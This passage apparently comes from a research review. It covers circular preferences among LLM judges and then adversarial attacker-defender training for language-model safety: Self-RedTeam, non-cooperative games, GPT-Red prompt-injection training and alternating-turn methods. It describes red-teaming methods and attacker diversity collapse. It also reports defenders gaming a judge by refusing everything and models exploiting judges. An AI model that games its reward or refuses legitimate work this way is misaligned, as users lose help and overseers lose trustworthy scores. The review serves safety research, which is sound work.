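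Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that results between closely related models are more lopsided than their scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beats the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3 percent. Such differences break the Bradley–Terry rule without changing which model wins. Bakshi and colleagues also tried statistical models that can represent circular preferences, but these predicted new votes almost no better.

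In an older set of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found no consistent ranking of all the models it selected, but GPT-4 still beat each of the others. A policy trained to win those comparisons would have had a clear target. Individual people also seem fairly consistent. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses of human and animal choices in which inconsistencies were relatively rare.

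Arena results average over many prompts, however, which could hide circles on particular ones. Studies of AI judges look at individual prompts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to general instructions, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) compared the coherence of summaries, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared long answers to questions.

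| Study | Judge | Circular triples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0 to 8.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9 to 22.9 |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, including GPT-4o mini | 0.8 to 4.1 |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7 |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2 |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3 |

A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce circles in 25 percent of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than chance. The figures from Jahan and colleagues may be higher partly because the figures exclude triples whose first two judgments already rule out a circle.

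Most of the lower rates could come from ordinary mistakes. If a judge had consistent preferences but made independent mistakes in 5 percent of comparisons, about 4.8 percent of triples would form circles. In the opening example, three independent judgments would form a circle 37 percent of the time. Gupta and Kumar also found that removing the circles from the judges' rankings did not consistently bring them closer to human rankings. They regard the circles as sparse noise, although a third to two-thirds of the documents had at least one.

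Xu and colleagues found no circles among 20 language models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions and showed it each pair of answers in both orders. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, conclude from earlier studies that weaker judges produce more circles, so current judges may produce fewer than these older ones.

Circular preferences thus seem to be real but weak, and weak circles need little damping. If each style in the example won 52 percent of the time instead of 70, a policy trained each round to its best penalised reply would settle whenever β was above about 0.012, compared with 0.115 before. Random mistakes are probably a bigger practical problem for these methods than true circles.

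Circular preferences could still matter more as training eliminates the clearly bad answers. GPT-4-Turbo's rate of circular preferences was 4.0 percent when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8.5 percent when all three were about equally good. Late in training, a policy chooses mostly among good answers, and a stable circle among those would be hardest to distinguish from noise.

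## Attacker and defender models trained against each other

Attacker-defender training gives two models opposing tasks, unlike preference games, where both policies have the same task. The attacker writes requests and earns reward when the defender responds unsafely, while the defender earns reward for staying safe and useful. A third model, the judge, usually scores the responses. Developers use the attacker for red teaming, the search for a model's failures. They hope it will keep finding new failures as the defender improves, which a fixed set of harmful requests cannot do.

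The defender may lose its resistance to old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. Training cycles if the attacker then returns to the old attacks, the defender relearns its resistance to them, and the process repeats. The attacker may also narrow to a few patterns that work, which leaves the defender without practice against other attacks. Training drifts if the lost variety does not return. If the judge scores only safety, the defender may exploit it by refusing every request, which earns a perfect score but makes the model useless.

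### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model in both roles. In this method, called Self-RedTeam, the model acts first as the attacker, rewriting a request, and then as the defender, answering it. The defender earns points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. These points are zero-sum, so the attacker loses what the defender gains. Half of the original requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything loses points.

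Sharing weights between the attacker and defender does not turn this game into ordinary training on one loss. If some weights affected only the attacks and the rest affected only the answers, the model would effectively be two separate learners, and their training could cycle.

The paper's theorem concerns a simpler game, in which an unsafe answer scores −1 and any safe answer, including a refusal, scores at least 0. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. If one prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send only that prompt, so the defender's equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium.

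Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge. The theorem also does not guarantee a useful defender. If the attacker sends only a request for which refusal is the best possible answer, a defender that refuses everything is in equilibrium with it.

The actual training also rewards keeping to a format and preserving the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these as constraints and write that the theorem still applies "verbatim". However, their constraints forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests, and the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof would need another fallback, such as a defender that refuses only harmful requests.

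In the experiments, self-play produced attacks that were 17.8 percent more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30 percent of the attacks under self-play.

The defender also improved. These are results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that its developers had already trained for safety. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of test requests, and AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with GPT-4o's:

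| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (%) | Harmful answers, HarmBench (%) | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary data | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, plus ordinary data | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| Self-play alone | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |

Self-play alone produced the safest model in the table but much worse general answers. The hidden reasoning that the model learned to write before each move is probably the cause, because self-play without it kept a win rate of 37.7 percent. However, without the reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8 percent of harmless requests, compared with 93.6 percent for the full method, so it had moved some way toward refusing everything.

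Liu and colleagues report that the defender improved steadily while the attacker's success declined, and they describe no repeated swings. Their charts average three runs, which could hide cycles that peaked at different times in each run. The trained model was also far from the theorem's ideal. Attacks that adapted over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the 14B model 66 percent of the time, down from 76 percent.

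### Separate models that train at the same time

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for the attacker and defender, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. They also reject the zero-sum reward, under which an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker succeeds only if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

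They tested several design choices on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and DAN is another collection of attacks:

| Version | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 16.6 | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| Judge scores answers singly, not in pairs | 30.8 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| No running average | 49.5 | 25.0 | 19.9 |

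Training the attacker helped, but the other two choices mattered more. With single scores, the reward curves looked better while the safety test results got worse. Paulus and colleagues suspect the models exploited the judge, although the two sets of curves also came from different judges.

The running average covers each model's recent weights, and the averaged models generate the exchanges used for training. Paulus and colleagues suggest that this smooths the updates and prevents overfitting to recent changes. Averaging probably does not work by damping rotation, because learners in the two-parameter GAN spiral outward when they respond to a lagging average of their opponent.

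The method did not always preserve usefulness. The Qwen model still answered 94.4 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, but the share Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) is a much larger project, in which OpenAI trained an attacker with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads contains instructions that conflict with those of its user or developer. The attacker and several defenders train simultaneously. A defender has to ignore the planted instruction and also finish the original task, so it gets no reward for refusing everything.

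Wallace and colleagues call the training "healthy and stable", based on smaller controlled runs. In one, the attacker's success against a particular defender repeatedly rose and dipped. They attribute the dips to the defender learning to resist one strategy before the attacker found another. A cycle would produce the same curve, so the curve by itself is weak evidence for their claim.

Two other, more convincing measurements make a full cycle during these runs seem unlikely. The defender's robustness on tests kept out of training rose almost without interruption. Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly every saved version of the defender, whereas in a cycle their success against a fixed defender would rise and fall. However, the robustness score is an average, so it could hide a loss of resistance to particular old attacks.

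The team also trained defenders against frozen attackers, which were ordinary language models instructed to attack. Some could query the defender and refine their attempts. Defenders that faced a trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This shows the value of a trained attacker, but it does not isolate the value of training both sides at once. That would require a comparison with an attacker that was fully trained first and then frozen.

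One defender was not enough because the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Defenders with different strengths make this less rewarding, since an attack that beats one may fail against another. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one did not always work on the others, so the attacker had evidently learned to adapt to its opponent. The paper describes the single-defender runs as preliminary and gives no measurements for them.

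OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a predecessor of the GPT-6.2 models. Earlier attackers had helped to train each main model since GPT-5.2, so attackers and defenders took turns across releases. GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily across successive models from GPT-5.3 onward, to below 4 percent against GPT-5.6. That is a good sign, though GPT-5.6 had the advantage of training on GPT-Red's attacks.

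### Freezing each side in turn

In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues strictly alternate training, freezing the defender while the attacker takes ten steps, then freezing the attacker while the defender takes ten. In the run they plot, both models' rewards fluctuated before converging after about 500 steps, and helpfulness on harmless requests stayed high.

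Training against a 14B attacker cut a Qwen2.5-7B defender's rate of harmful answers from 18.8 to 4.7 percent on HarmBench and from 85.9 to 21.2 percent on WildJailbreak. The defender still answered 93.6 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 95.6 percent before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare these results with figures copied from Paulus and colleagues, but the two teams' measurements differ. In the earlier paper, the same model answered only 82.4 percent of XSTest's harmless requests before training.

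They also compared turns of ten steps with turns of one, using three random seeds for each:

| Steps per turn | Harmful answers, HarmBench (%) | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (%) | Harmful answers, DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues list alternating in ten-step turns as one of the components that improve safety, but all three differences are within the variation between seeds. These runs also stopped at 300 steps, well before the plotted run converged. Turns of 100 steps or more would better test whether turn length matters.

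The attacker's starting strength seems to matter too. When both models started without adversarial training, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first. *MAGIC* (2026), which also freezes each side in turn, and *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also first train the attacker on examples.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a small set of framings despite the alternating training. Two methods for keeping its word choices more random did not solve the problem. They suggest that the narrow set of framings is why the defender remained weak against the unfamiliar attacks in DAN.

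*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the narrowing in three runs with a similar design. The measure was the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same request, relative to the untrained attacker. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, it had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63, while attacks succeeded more often.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports a follow-up that compared an updated defender with a frozen one. After 12 attacker updates, diversity was 0.89 with the updated defender and 0.50 with the frozen one. After 24 updates, it was 0.55 and 0.52. Updating the defender seems to have delayed the loss of diversity without preventing it. However, there was only one run of each kind, and their diversity already differed by 0.16 after two updates, when their settings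 were still identical.

The range of attacks probably narrowed because the attacker's reward depends only on success. Successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so rewarding them favours a narrower range. Tava did not test this by changing the reward.

Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed more varied, perhaps because its defender kept up with the attacker. In Tava's runs, the attacker could take up to 128 small steps for about every 12 the defender took. In the final check, the defender correctly handled all the training examples tested, but 57 to 65 percent of new attacks succeeded.

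### Testing against earlier attackers

A defender's score against its current attacker cannot show whether it has forgotten older attacks. Consider two imaginary training runs. In one, each new attacker finds a new kind of attack and the defender remembers all its old defences. In the other, the attacker alternates between two kinds, and the defender forgets one whenever it learns the other. In both runs each new attacker succeeds 60 percent of the time at first, and training the defender lowers this to 10 percent. The training charts are identical, but a test of the fourth defender against every attacker so far tells the runs apart:

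| Attack success against defender 4 (%) | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender remembers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Defender forgets | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

Repeating the test for every defender would show whether defenders lose resistance once or repeatedly lose and regain it. In the forgetful run, attacker 1 succeeds against the four defenders 10, 60, 10 and 60 percent of the time. Testing each defender against its own attacker and all earlier ones would take 325 pairings in a run with 25 saved pairs of models.

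Researchers who evolve competing programs and robots have long used such tests. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes how work on predator and prey robots introduced the "master tournament", in which the best individual of each generation competes against the best opponents of all generations. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) explains that steady scores can mean either that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally fast. It also describes testing against opponents from a separate run, which for language models could reveal a defender that resists only the attackers it trained against.

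The main results of Self-RedTeam and of Bullwinkel and colleagues do not include a test against all earlier attackers. Both teams test finished defenders on public collections of attacks, which shows how robust a defender is but not what it forgot during training. GPT-Red comes closest to such a test, with a grid of saved attackers and defenders. Wallace and colleagues use the grid to show that attackers improved, but do not discuss whether defenders forgot anything. Early attackers generally did poorly in the grid, which is mildly reassuring.

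Training can also use saved opponents. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another. Each new program competes against all previous champions, and the paper reports that this avoids cycles. Using past champions matters most when strategies beat one another in a circle. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) trains a game-playing agent against a population of opponents to make it harder to exploit.

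*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trains a language model defender against all previous versions of the attacker "to prevent cyclic learning". The resulting agents resisted attacks better than the original model and completed more of their tasks. Those gains don't show that training would have cycled without the older attackers. Testing that would require a run against only the latest attacker.

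However, the 2015 review warns that old opponents can draw effort away from the current generation, and the problem grows as the collection does. Old opponents may not preserve variety either, since the Core War programs tended to converge on one general-purpose behaviour. Convergence could help a defender that learned to resist many attacks in the same way, but if the attacker converged, the defender would have fewer kinds of attack to practise on.
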